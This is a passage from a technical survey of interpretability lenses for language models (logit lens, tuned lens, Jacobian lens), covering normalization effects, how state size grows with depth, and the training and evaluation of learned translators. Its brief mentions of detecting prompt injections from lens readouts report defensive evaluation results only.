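Suppose that late layers make one coordinate ten times larger than its neighbors, and that training gives it a gain of 0.1 to compensate. At mid-depth the coordinate may still be about the same size as its neighbors, in which case the gain shrinks it to a tenth of their size and nearly removes whatever it encodes from the readout. A coordinate that is usually small at the end can have a large gain, which would exaggerate it at mid-depth. Unlike division by the state's size, these distortions can change which token ranks first.

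Some indirect evidence suggests that borrowed gains cause problems. *GlobEnc* (2022) estimates how much each input token matters to BERT, whose layers each contain two normalizations. Including only the first normalization in the calculation made the results agree less with a gradient-based benchmark. The paper tentatively attributes this drop to unusually large or small gains in particular coordinates. The effect on the logit lens should be easy to measure by decoding the same early states with and without the gains.

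### How fast states grow

Adding an update $u$ to a state $h$ gives a squared length of

$$\|h+u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \|u\|^2 + 2\,h\cdot u$$

The state shrinks only if the update points far enough against it, so addition alone tends to lengthen it, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes. To make the state 4.5% longer, an update in the same direction must be 4.5% as long as the state, while an update at a right angle must be about 30% as long.

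Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* that the residual stream norm in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or by a factor of about 4.9 in total. At least part of this growth seems to be built into the weights. When they fed random inputs of a fixed size into the feed-forward networks of layers 30 to 43, the outputs grew with depth at the same rate as the real ones.

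Their preferred explanation for why states grow with depth is that a layer receives only a normalized state, which makes it hard to subtract the right amount to erase old information. A layer can instead write new information at a larger size, which outweighs the old without erasing it. In some EleutherAI models, however, states shrank over part of the depth.

Growth also varies among newer models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports a factor of 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B over the layers it analyzes, compared with 4.3 for GPT-2 Small. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) found that updates in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models are nearly at right angles to the stream throughout. Growth in those models therefore requires fairly large updates. The paper also reports especially strong updates in the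 last phase, which align the winning token's representation with the unembedding.

At 4.5% growth per layer, the state takes about 52 layers to grow tenfold. If the final state is ten times the size of an early one, the lens multiplies the early state's actual contribution to every logit by ten. Suppose this contribution puts one token 1 point ahead of the other 50,256 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, which are all tied. On its own, this would give the token a probability of 0.005%. The lens still ranks the token first, but with a lead of 10 points and a probability of 30%, which makes it look like a serious prediction.

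### Coordinates that shrink everything else

Very large coordinates affect the division too. In a state with 4,096 coordinates, where one is 100 and the rest are 1 or −1, the root mean square is 1.86. Dividing by it reduces the large coordinate to 54 and the others to about half their size. If a token's unembedding row has 0.05 for the large coordinate, that coordinate adds 2.7 to the token's logit and multiplies its odds by about 15. Without normalization, it would multiply them by about 150.

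Raising the coordinate to 1,000 changes its own contribution very little, because a normalized coordinate cannot exceed √4096, or 64, before the gain. But it divides everything else by about 16, and raising the coordinate to 10,000 divides everything else by 156. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) describes activations this large, which often exceed the median by a factor of 10,000 or more.

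*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, once a massive activation appears at a position, the state there keeps nearly the same direction across the middle layers and across different inputs. Because normalization keeps only the state's direction, the lens may return almost the same readout at such positions for any text.

Studies differ on how many positions this affects. Sun and colleagues traced the extreme values to a few tokens, but *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports massive activations at every token in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, with larger values in larger models. The two studies may use different thresholds. Either way, a few extreme positions can dominate an average of state lengths. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's state grows in length from about 500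 to 3,600 in one early layer, close to ten times the length at other positions.

Models also use this shrinking to adjust their confidence. Some neurons in the last feed-forward network have large output weights but change all logits by about the same amount, which has little direct effect on the probabilities. They affect the probabilities indirectly, by changing the size of the state and therefore how much the normalization shrinks it. For example, suppose the state has a third coordinate with zero weight in the unembedding. With RMSNorm, the state (3, 4, 0) gives Y a probability of 59%, while (3, 4, 12) gives it 53%.

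Baroni and colleagues tested three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium by fixing each one at its average activation. This raised the loss, but not in a version of the model that divides by a fixed number instead of the state's size. A lens applied before the last feed-forward network leaves out these neurons' adjustment, so its confidence may be wrong even when it ranks the tokens correctly.

### Other ways to set the scale

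Several variants of the lens handle size or gains differently. Some of them change which tokens come out on top, and others change only the probabilities:

| Change to the logit lens | Token ranking | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the final state's size, with no constant added to the logits | Same | Changes |
| Divide by the final state's size, with a constant added | Can change | Changes |
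| Rescale the state before normalizing it | Same | Same |
| Move the gains into the unembedding | Same | Same |
| Leave the gains out or apply them twice | Can change | Can change |
| Leave out the shift | Can change | Can change |

Dividing by the final state's size multiplies all the logits at a position by the same number. In the two-token example, this lowers the lens's probability for Y from 0.65 to 0.60 in the first text and from 0.74 to 0.70 in the second. Y still ranks first in both, so hit@k stays the same, but KL divergence, perplexity and vocabulary bias change.

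TransformerLens, a popular software library for this kind of analysis, has switched from one convention to the other. Its older code (*Coverage for transformer_lens/*) divides every layer's state by the final state's size, while its June 2026 code (*Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, 2026) recomputes the size for each state, so probability curves from the two versions are not comparable. The documentation for both versions lists the same ranks for the word "road" after "Why did the chicken cross the". This is expected from the arithmetic, although the maintainers may not have rerun the example.

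Constants are an exception to the rule because they do not shrink with the state. LayerNorm's shift adds the same vector, $W_U\beta$, to the logits for every text, so it counts for more when the rest of the readout is smaller. This matters in GPT-2, where the constant favors common tokens. In the forum post *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a self-described beginner found a correlation of 0.656 between the constant and the logarithm of token frequency. Subtracting the constant moved the median rank of the model's top token in the earliest layer's readout from 43 to 910. The test used only 60 prompts, but a change this large suggests that much of the apparent early success came from the constant's bias toward common tokens.

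Rescaling the state before the final normalization has no effect, because normalization undoes it. Rescaling can matter if the lens adds something to the state between those two steps. For example, nostalgebraist's 2021 repair runs the last layer on the early state and adds the result. Because that layer normalizes its input, its update may be sized for a large final state even when the early state is much smaller. If the update is 30% as long as the final state and the early state is 10% as long, the update is three times as long as the early state. Enlarging the early state first would make the update relatively smaller and could change the token ranking.

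Moving the gains into the unembedding multiplies each of its columns by the matching gain. This doesn't change the result of the calculation, but it can cause mistakes. The Tuned Lens tutorial tells users to load GPT-2 without this step because its lens already applies the final normalization and would otherwise apply the gains twice.

The newer lenses keep the final normalization. *REVEAL* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the Jacobian lens with its matrix before the normalization, so multiplying that matrix by a constant has no effect. The tuned lens also applies its matrix before the normalization, but it adds an offset that does not scale with the state, so the state's size affects the result. *IG-Lens* (2026) follows the change through both the normalization and the softmax, so the layers' contributions add up exactly to the total change in a token's probability.

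### Normalization in other places

BERT and other post-norm models normalize after each addition:

$$h_{\ell+1} = \text{Norm}\big(h_\ell + F_{\ell+1}(h_\ell)\big)$$

*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) derives that the expected size of the state then stays constant with depth, whereas it grows when each layer normalizes only its input. Early contributions can still shrink when the state's size is constant. If every update lengthens the state by 4.5% and normalization then shrinks it back, an early layer's contribution falls to a tenth of its original size after 52 layers (ignoring the gains). This is the same relative loss as when the state grows tenfold and the contribution keeps its size.

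Setting the later updates to zero leaves the later normalizations in place, each with its own gains. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) builds a lens this way for Leela, a chess-playing network. It removes the later updates and the shifts but runs the state through every remaining normalization, so the readout depends on the gains of all those layers.

Some newer designs aim to limit growth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes several, including Peri-Norm, which normalizes each block's output before adding it to the stream. This should narrow the gap in size between early states and the final one. The logit lens formula still applies because the stream is still a running sum. Gemma 2 also normalizes block outputs, which may explain why its states grow so slowly. Hyper-Connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones, so the researcher has to decide how to combine them before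 using the unembedding.

Baroni and colleagues removed the division by size altogether. They fine-tuned all four sizes of GPT-2 to divide by a fixed number in every normalization, which raised the loss on a filtered test set by 0.03 to 0.10 over the best version that kept LayerNorm. In these models, an early state's own scale is the same as the final scale, so the error in attributing logits to attention heads fell from 49% to zero in GPT-2 Small. However, the models became overconfident, and a fixed scale doesn't correct a missing constant or a change of encoding between layers.

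## The tuned lens and the case for a learned correction

The tuned lens passes each early state through a learned map before the final normalization, so it can correct for a missing constant and a change of encoding. Belrose and colleagues argue that early states already contain usable predictions of the next token and that one simple map per layer is enough to reveal them. If so, most of the noise in the logit lens's early readouts comes from the decoding step rather than the states.

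Two limits on the translator support this view. It works on one position at a time and has no attention, so it cannot bring in information from earlier words. If its readout depends on how the sentence began, that information must already be in the state. The translator is also an affine map, which only multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant, so it can compute little that is new.

Belrose and colleagues also give a reason to expect predictions in early states. They think each layer slightly improves a running guess, a process they call iterative inference. In Pythia 6.9B, they compared each layer's update with the gradient of the loss, the direction that increases the model's error fastest. At every layer, at least 95% of updates pointed at least slightly against the gradient. The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, so at most 0.25% of an update's squared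 length lay along the gradient, and the rest may do something else. They also found that removing any single layer except the first barely raised the perplexity, which suggests that neighboring layers encode information in similar ways.

### An offset, then a matrix

To make up for the constant that later layers add, the first step is a learned offset $b_\ell$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

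In the missing-constant example, the later layers added (2, 0) for both texts. Adding this offset to the mid-depth states (1, 2) and (1, 4) gives the final states (3, 2) and (3, 4), so the lens then gives exactly the model's output.

An offset cannot undo a rotation, so the second step adds a learned matrix $A_\ell$. With the model's own final normalization and unembedding written out, the tuned lens is

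$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

In the rotation example, the later layers took $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$. This matrix does the same:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

It turns (1, −3) into (3, 1) and (3, −1) into (1, 3), so the lens correctly predicts X for the first text and Y for the second.

If $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero, the tuned lens is the logit lens. On the training text, the best possible translator therefore matches the model's output at least as well as the logit lens does.

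The tuned lens applies an affine map, which can miss information that a more flexible decoder would find. The documentation for *Tuned Lens*, FAR and EleutherAI's software library for the method, is therefore too strong in describing the readout as the best prediction available from a layer's state. Suppose the correct token is X for the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and Y for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With two tokens and RMSNorm, the lens's choice depends only on which side of a straight line the state falls, and no straight line separates these pairs. A small feed-forward network could separate them. So a failure of the tuned lens does not show that a state lacks the answer.

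### Training on the model's own output

Training adjusts each translator to minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q_\ell$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big]$$

The training target is the model's own output, not the next token in the text. With natural logarithms, the derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of token $v$ is $q_\ell(v) - p(v)$. Training therefore raises a token's logit when the lens gives it less probability than the model does, and the derivative is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

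Suppose a model wrongly favors "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, giving it 70% and "Canberra" 30%, while the lens gives each 50%. Training the lens on the model's output pushes "Sydney" up and "Canberra" down, each with a strength of 0.2. Training it on text where the answer is "Canberra" would push both in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.5. With enough such examples, the lens might learn to produce the right answer from a state for which the model's own output is wrong.

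Belrose and colleagues chose the model's output as the target so that training would not reward the tuned lens for learning things that the model has not learned. Training a probe on correct answers does reward this, as when Nadaf's probes exploited which colors were common.

The protection applies to the model as a whole, not to the layer under study. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes it as a guarantee that the lens cannot learn anything beyond what the model has already computed. But the target comes from the last layer, so training also rewards a translator for reproducing what later layers add, as far as an affine map can. Critics therefore argue that the tuned lens gives the model's final answer rather than what the layer itself has computed, and this is the main argument for the Jacobian lens.

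The same paper shows why the choice of target is useful. It tested six Qwen 3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 models on sequences from artificial random processes with known next-token probabilities. The tuned lens's readouts came closest to those probabilities in the early to middle layers, and later layers moved the output slightly away from them. The lens was not trained on the correct probabilities, so it could not have learned them from its target. The paper suggests that patterns learned in pretraining dominate in later layers. Another possible explanation is that the lens, as a simple map, smooths out some of the model's errors.

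### The recipe and its cost

Belrose and colleagues start each translator as the identity, so training begins from the logit lens. They keep the model fixed and train the translators for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65.5 million tokens. They use stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a linearly declining learning rate. Where they can, they train on text from the validation set of the model's own pretraining data, and they test on separate text.

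Training also uses a weight decay of 0.001, which shrinks the learned parameters slightly at each step. *LatentLens* (2026), which follows this recipe closely, writes the translator as $h + Wh + b$, with $W$ starting at zero. With this form, weight decay pulls the map toward the identity, so the tuned lens tends to depart from the logit lens only where doing so improves the fit.

An alternative would be to train a completely new unembedding for each layer. This takes many more parameters, because an unembedding has a row for every vocabulary token, while a translator is a square matrix as wide as the hidden state, plus an offset. The sizes below follow from model dimensions listed by Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*:

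| Model | Width | Vocabulary | One translator | One new unembedding | Translators for all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 50,257 | 0.59 million | 38.6 million | 7.1 million |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 16.8 million | 525 million | 537 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8,192 | 128,256 | 67.1 million | 1.05 billion | 5.4 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 128,256 | 268 million | 2.1 billion | 33.8 billion |

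The saving is roughly the vocabulary size divided by the width, so it falls from a factor of 65 in GPT-2 Small to 8 in the largest Llama. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding also required considerably more steps and larger batches, and often gave worse perplexity. Another advantage of keeping the original unembedding is that the readout still uses the model's own direction for each token.

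For the tuned-lens paper, training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. Training can take longer on weaker hardware, even for a small model. One coauthor's training log, Levmckinney's *pythia-160m-deduped* (2023), records 3 hours and 39 minutes on a single A10 GPU.

### What improved in 2023

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. It had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. It also had lower perplexity in the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM families.

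The tuned lens helped most clearly on GPT-Neo-2.7B, where it gave interpretable predictions before layer 21 and the logit lens did not. Both lenses kept the model's last layer in this comparison, so the affine map alone did not produce these predictions. On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens both with and without the last layer.

Vocabulary bias also fell well below the logit lens's 4 to 5 bits in GPT-Neo-2.7B. This is a real improvement in the readout, but it adds little independent support for the method, because the training target nearly guarantees it. KL divergence has the property that averaging the distributions first can only lower it:

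$$D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_\ell) \le \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big]$$

The left side is the vocabulary bias and the right side is the training loss, so any translator with a loss of 1 bit has a vocabulary bias of at most 1 bit on the same text.

The transfer results are more informative, because the translators weren't trained for transfer. A translator usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss. In Pythia 12B, the loss grew as the layers' covariances drifted apart, which fits the idea that translators correct for drift. Moving a translator from a layer with the large outlier coordinates to one without them caused a larger loss than the reverse.

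Translators also transferred between models. Belrose and colleagues used translators trained on LLaMA 13B with Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, keeping Vicuna's own unembedding. On general web text, the KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators trained on Vicuna. On chat conversations, they found no significant difference. Fine-tuning had apparently changed the encodings very little, at least in the directions the lens uses.

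Prompts with misleading examples give the most striking evidence that early states hold predictions of their own. Earlier research with the logit lens had found that when the worked examples in a prompt have wrong labels, middle layers can give better answers than the final output. Experiments with the tuned lens found the same effect in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, where accuracy peaked 40% to 45% of the way through each network, then fell to chance at the last layer. A lens that only reproduced the final output could not show this peak. The translators were trained on ordinary text, which probably contains few such prompts, so they would have had little chance to learn how late layers respond to them.

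Belrose and colleagues also used the sequence of readouts to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model. For each prompt, they recorded the probabilities of the possible answers at every layer of Pythia 12B and flagged unusual sequences with standard outlier detection. They scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a random attacked prompt is rated more unusual than a random normal one. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens. But a simpler method that uses only a middle layer's hidden states also scored 1.00, and the tuned lens beat it on only one of the nine tasks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the logit lens did better than the tuned lens. Good detection shows that the readouts differ between normal and attacked prompts, but they could differ without being accurate predictions.

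### Does the model use what the lens reads?

A trained decoder can use patterns in the hidden state that the model itself does not use. Belrose and colleagues therefore checked whether changing the hidden state along directions that affect the lens's output also changes the model's output.

Their first test, causal basis extraction, starts by measuring how much the lens depends on a direction $v$. They replace the state's component along $v$ with its average over many texts, and compute how far the readout moves:

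$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the lens and $r(h,v)$ is the state after the replacement. The researchers find the direction with the largest influence $\sigma$, then the most influential direction orthogonal to it, and so on. They then make the same replacements inside the running model and measure the effect on its real output.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the influence of each direction on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but a small one on the model, so the lens was not relying on information that the model ignores. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and every direction had an effect of at least 0.002 bits on the model.

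The correlation is strong, but it was measured at layer 18 of a 24-layer network, so it does not settle what happens in early layers. States also vary much more along some directions than others, and replacing a highly variable component with its average removes more from the state. Both the lens and the model may react strongly to high-variance directions for that reason alone. Comparing directions with similar variance would help rule this out.

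The second test, stimulus-response alignment, checks whether directions that influence the lens and the model equally also affect them in the same way. Changing a direction could raise the lens's probability for "dog" but the model's probability for "cat", and the direction would still count as important to both. For each layer of Pythia 160M, the researchers took the 10 most influential directions and replaced the part of one position's state along them with the corresponding part from another text. The change in the lens's readout is the stimulus, and the change in the model's output is the response.

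To compare them, write $s_v$ and $r_v$ for the two changes in the log-probability of token $v$, after subtracting each one's weighted average. The weights $w_v$ are the model's original output probabilities, so that rare tokens count for little. The alignment is

$$\text{sim}(s,r) = \frac{\sum_v w_v s_v r_v}{\sqrt{\sum_v w_v s_v^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_v w_v r_v^2}}$$

For example, suppose three tokens have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the lens's log-probabilities for them change by 1, −1 and −1. If the model's log-probabilities change by 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, the alignment is 1, because the two changes differ only in size. If the model's change by 0, 1 and −1.5 instead, the alignment is 0.

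Alignment was lower at early layers, where the tuned lens produces its most surprising predictions, and rose with depth. It was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, but each lens had its own set of important directions, so the two curves come from different interventions.

Neither test can show whether a prediction is already in the state. Suppose a state holds only "Mars", and later layers retrieve the fact that Mars is red. If a translator has learned the same step, swapping "Mars" for another planet will change the lens's predicted color and the model's in the same way, and the lens will pass both tests.

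### Fitting the final state instead of the output

At about the same time, Alexander Yom Din and colleagues developed a closely related method in *Jump to Conclusions*. They used linear regression to predict the final hidden state $h_L$ from an earlier one:

$$\min_A \sum \|A h_\ell - h_L\|^2$$

Their map has no offset, and they fitted it to one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. Fitting it takes far less computation than training on the output, because it doesn't require scoring vocabulary tokens.

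With the map, the readout's top token in the early layers of the largest GPT-2 matched the model's top token 28% to 45% of the time and was among the model's top 10 62% to 82% of the time. Up to layer 44 of 48, the exact match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than without the map. For BERT, a model that fills in missing words, a person judged whether the top five tokens fit grammatically in 50 sentences. With the map, 85.4% of the tokens fit, compared with 52.8% without it.

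These results matter for the tuned lens because training on two different targets produced early readouts that often match the final output. The two results are not fully independent, though, because the final state also contains everything the later layers add, and a regression can also learn to predict those additions. Leaving out the offset does not rule out constant predictions, because if all the states at a layer share a large average component, the matrix can map that component to almost any fixed vector.

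Regression onto the final state and training on KL divergence treat uncertainty differently. When a state could lead to several final states, regression learns to predict their average, which tends to be a shorter vector than any of them. The final normalization scales this average back up, which can make the readout too confident. Training on KL divergence penalizes overconfidence directly.

One practical use of the maps is early exit, which saves computation by stopping once a readout's confidence is high enough. With the maps, Din and colleagues could skip 13.8% of layers in 24-layer GPT-2 while keeping 95% agreement with the full model, compared with 5.9% without them. Applying maps fitted on Wikipedia to news, or the reverse, lowered GPT-2's precision by 5.5% to 8% on average but hardly affected BERT's.

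*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) replaces the full matrix with a narrow map that compresses the state to 1% of its width and then expands it again, using 2% as many parameters. Full regression fits each output coordinate separately, but a narrow map has to share its capacity between them. Under squared error, the coordinates with the largest variance get most of that capacity, even if they have little effect on the next token.

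### Low-rank translators

The tuned lens becomes expensive in large models because a translator's size grows with the square of the model's width. Low-rank translators keep the state as it is and learn only a small correction:

$$A_\ell = I + P_\ell Q_\ell$$

For a state with $d$ coordinates, $P_\ell$ has $r$ columns and $Q_\ell$ has $r$ rows, so the correction acts along at most $r$ directions. It has $2dr$ parameters instead of $d^2$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 64$, that is about 524,000 parameters, or 3% of the number in the full matrix.

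Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026), in *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability*, trained low-rank lenses for OLMo, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 32 billion parameters. These lenses had about 95% fewer parameters than full tuned lenses, and their KL divergence from the model's output differed from that of the full lenses by an average of 0.12 to 0.15 per layer. Both types also worked without retraining on instruction-tuned versions of the same models, though the low-rank lenses' performance dropped somewhat more. This extends the Vicuna result to newer and larger models.

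Researchers disagree about why low-rank translators work. Trimigno and colleagues argue that full translators are already close to low-rank, because their effective rank is below 3% of the width in OLMo models, but another of their measures is around half the width. In GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the best rank-64 approximation keeps only 59% of the squared size of the learned correction. Cutting a full translator down to rank 64 raised the last layer's KL divergence by 54%, but a translator trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full one. Training at the lower rank finds a different map that works nearly as well, because a translator only has to be right for states the model produces, and only in ways that affect the output.

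The same experiment shows how much the readouts can depend on the choice of map:

| Translator | Parameters relative to full rank | Average KL divergence from the output | Same top token as the full-rank lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank | 100% | 0.78 bits | 100% |
| Rank 8 | 2.1% | 1.15 bits | 57% |
| Rank 64 | 16.7% | 0.87 bits | 70% |
| Rank 384 | 100% | 0.78 bits | 79% |

The rank-384 lens matches the model's output as well as the full-rank lens does, but the two lenses have different top tokens at a fifth of positions. Random variation in training may explain some of this. At the earliest layer, the rank-64 lens's top token matches the full-rank lens's only 57% of the time. An individual prediction from an early layer therefore depends partly on the translator, even when the lens is accurate on average.

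Pettyjohn and colleagues also reduced the memory needed to score the whole vocabulary during training. The simplest shortcut compares only the model's most likely tokens. With 512 tokens, it lowered peak memory from 16.3 to 4.8 GB in GPT-2 Small, but the average KL divergence in the first four layers rose from 1.47 to 2.35 bits. Adding a random sample of the other tokens brought the divergence back down to 1.53 bits, using 8.2 GB. The simplest version is therefore a poor choice for reading early layers.

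With these savings, they trained 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B, covering the residual stream and the inputs and outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. Together the lenses have 509 million parameters, less than a tenth of what one full translator per layer would need. Training took about 360 hours on machines with four A100 GPUs each. They also ran eight training steps for Llama 3.1 405B, which showed that the method runs at that scale but did not produce a useful lens.

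### How researchers use the tuned lens now

Researchers still use the translators released by Belrose and colleagues' project. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied them to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those early guesses later changed. The paper interprets them as the model's own statistical guesses, but a learned offset in the translator could produce similar guesses from states that hold no prediction.

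The researchers also ran a check that does not involve the lens. While Pythia 6.9B answered multiple-choice questions, they replaced its state at one layer with a state from a task that labels text as positive or negative. After a swap in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. After a later swap, it answered "positive" or "negative". The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. This is good evidence that the lens correctly shows the depth at which the answer format is set, but it does not test the lens's predictions about which option is correct.

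Lombardo and colleagues trained new tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. In the two 32B models, the tuned lens's top token after the first layer already matched the model's final top token at about 20% of positions, while the logit lens's top token almost never matched until late in the network. They conclude that predictive information is present from the start but is not aligned with the unembedding. Some of this information may be very simple, since the state after one layer still holds the current token, and knowing which token tends to follow it is enough for many correct guesses.

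Other uses depend less on whether the readout is a prediction. Pettyjohn and colleagues detected prompt injections better with their lenses for Llama 3.3 70B than with the logit lens on two sets of science questions (AUROC 0.80 against 0.68 on one, and 0.67 against 0.56 on the other). In Llama 3 8B, they looked for toxic words in the readouts of different components, then tried to reduce toxicity by changing those components. Components where toxicity was more visible tended to be worse places to intervene (rank correlation −0.43).

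A better match to the final output does not help with every task. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used lenses to choose the layer at which adding a vector would best change a model's answers. On Gemma-2-2B, the tuned lens made middle layers much more readable, but the logit lens identified the best layer or came close for four of five kinds of question, while the tuned lens did so for only one. Nadaf tried to decode the task-specific vectors that steer models toward correct answers with a trained translator, but almost all of them remained unreadable. That translator was trained to minimize squared error, though, so the result may not hold for one trained on KL divergence.

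The tuned lens also did little to improve readouts at image positions. *LatentLens* tested four pairs of language and vision models and counted how many of these readouts were interpretable. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one pair and did worse on the other three. A likely reason is that vision-language models are usually not trained to predict the next word at image positions, so the final output there is a poor target for a translator.

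## The Jacobian lens and the case against training on the output

The final output can be a poor training target for ordinary text too. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a lens trained to match the output learns to show that output early, which hides the steps leading to it. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, isn't trained to match the output. It measures how small changes to an early state affect the model's last states, and uses the average effect to decode the early state.

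The intermediate steps are concepts that a model works out and uses but doesn't output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify a spider, but the next token should be "8". Training on the output penalizes a lens for showing "spider" here, because the model's final output gives that token very little probability. It also rewards the lens for using any signal in the state that correlates with the output, even if later layers never use it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call the tuned lens's objective correlational rather than causal.

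### From small changes to a lens

A small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer state at the same position and, through attention, at later positions. If the change is small enough, its effect is nearly linear, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe it. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the shift in coordinate $i$ of the final-layer state per unit of change in coordinate $j$ of the layer-$\ell$ state.

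The Jacobian differs from text to text, because the model uses the same concept in different ways. The next step is therefore to average it over source positions $t$, over present and later target positions $t'$, and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The lens multiplies a state by this matrix, then applies the model's own output step:

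$$\text{JacobianLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The top tokens are the words that the state tends to make the model produce, now or later, averaged over many contexts.

The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. At a single position, one layer turns $h_\ell$ into $h_\ell + F_{\ell+1}(h_\ell)$, so its Jacobian is

$$\frac{\partial h_{\ell+1}}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial F_{\ell+1}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

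Multiplying these matrices for all the remaining layers gives the Jacobian of the rest of the network. The logit lens treats every $\partial F$ as zero, which leaves only $I$.

In the earlier rotation example, the later layers mapped $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$. The Jacobian is the rotation matrix, so the Jacobian lens gives the model's exact output. In the missing-constant example, the later layers added $(2, 0)$ to both states. A constant has a derivative of zero, so the Jacobian is the identity and the lens makes the same mistakes as the logit lens. The Jacobian lens can therefore correct for representational drift, but it has no offset to make up for a missing constant.

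Computing the matrices takes many passes through the model but little text. Each text needs one backward pass (the procedure that computes derivatives during training) for every coordinate of the last state. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 texts, that is about 4.1 million passes, although each pass covers all layers and passes can run in batches. The tuned lens's standard recipe uses about 500 times as much text. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens needed only 10 texts to beat both other lenses at finding intermediate concepts, and that more text helped only modestly.

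They also tried several changes to the method. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes adds noise to the readouts. Blocking the part of the effect that comes from changes in attention patterns gave directions with somewhat more influence on the output. Using medians instead of means made little difference.

### A two-coordinate example

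Suppose the unembedding reads the score for "Mars" from the first coordinate and the score for "red" from the second. At mid-depth, the state is $(m, c)$, where $m$ is the strength of the evidence for Mars and $c$ is 1 if the text asks for a color. The later layers keep $m$ and use both values to write the score for "red":

$$f(m, c) = (m,\ 2mc)$$

For a question about the color of Mars, the state (2, 1) becomes (2, 4), and the model outputs "red".

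To find the Jacobian at this state, raise each coordinate by 0.1 in turn. Raising the first gives (2.1, 4.2), a change of (0.1, 0.2). Raising the second gives (2, 4.4), a change of (0, 0.4). Dividing by 0.1 gives the two columns of the first matrix below. The second matrix is the Jacobian for an unrelated text whose state is (0, 0):

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

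If two texts in ten ask about the color of Mars and the other eight are unrelated, the average is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Jacobian lens maps (2, 1) to (2, 1.6), so it ranks "Mars" just ahead of "red". A tuned lens trained on the same ten texts can match the model perfectly by keeping the first coordinate and multiplying the second by 4. It maps (2, 1) to (2, 4), so it ranks "red" first.

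The Jacobian lens shows the intermediate step here only because questions about the color of Mars are fairly rare. If they made up more than a quarter of the texts it averages over, it would show "red" as well. Its reading of a state's general tendency therefore depends on the choice of texts.

### Readouts from Claude Sonnet 4.5

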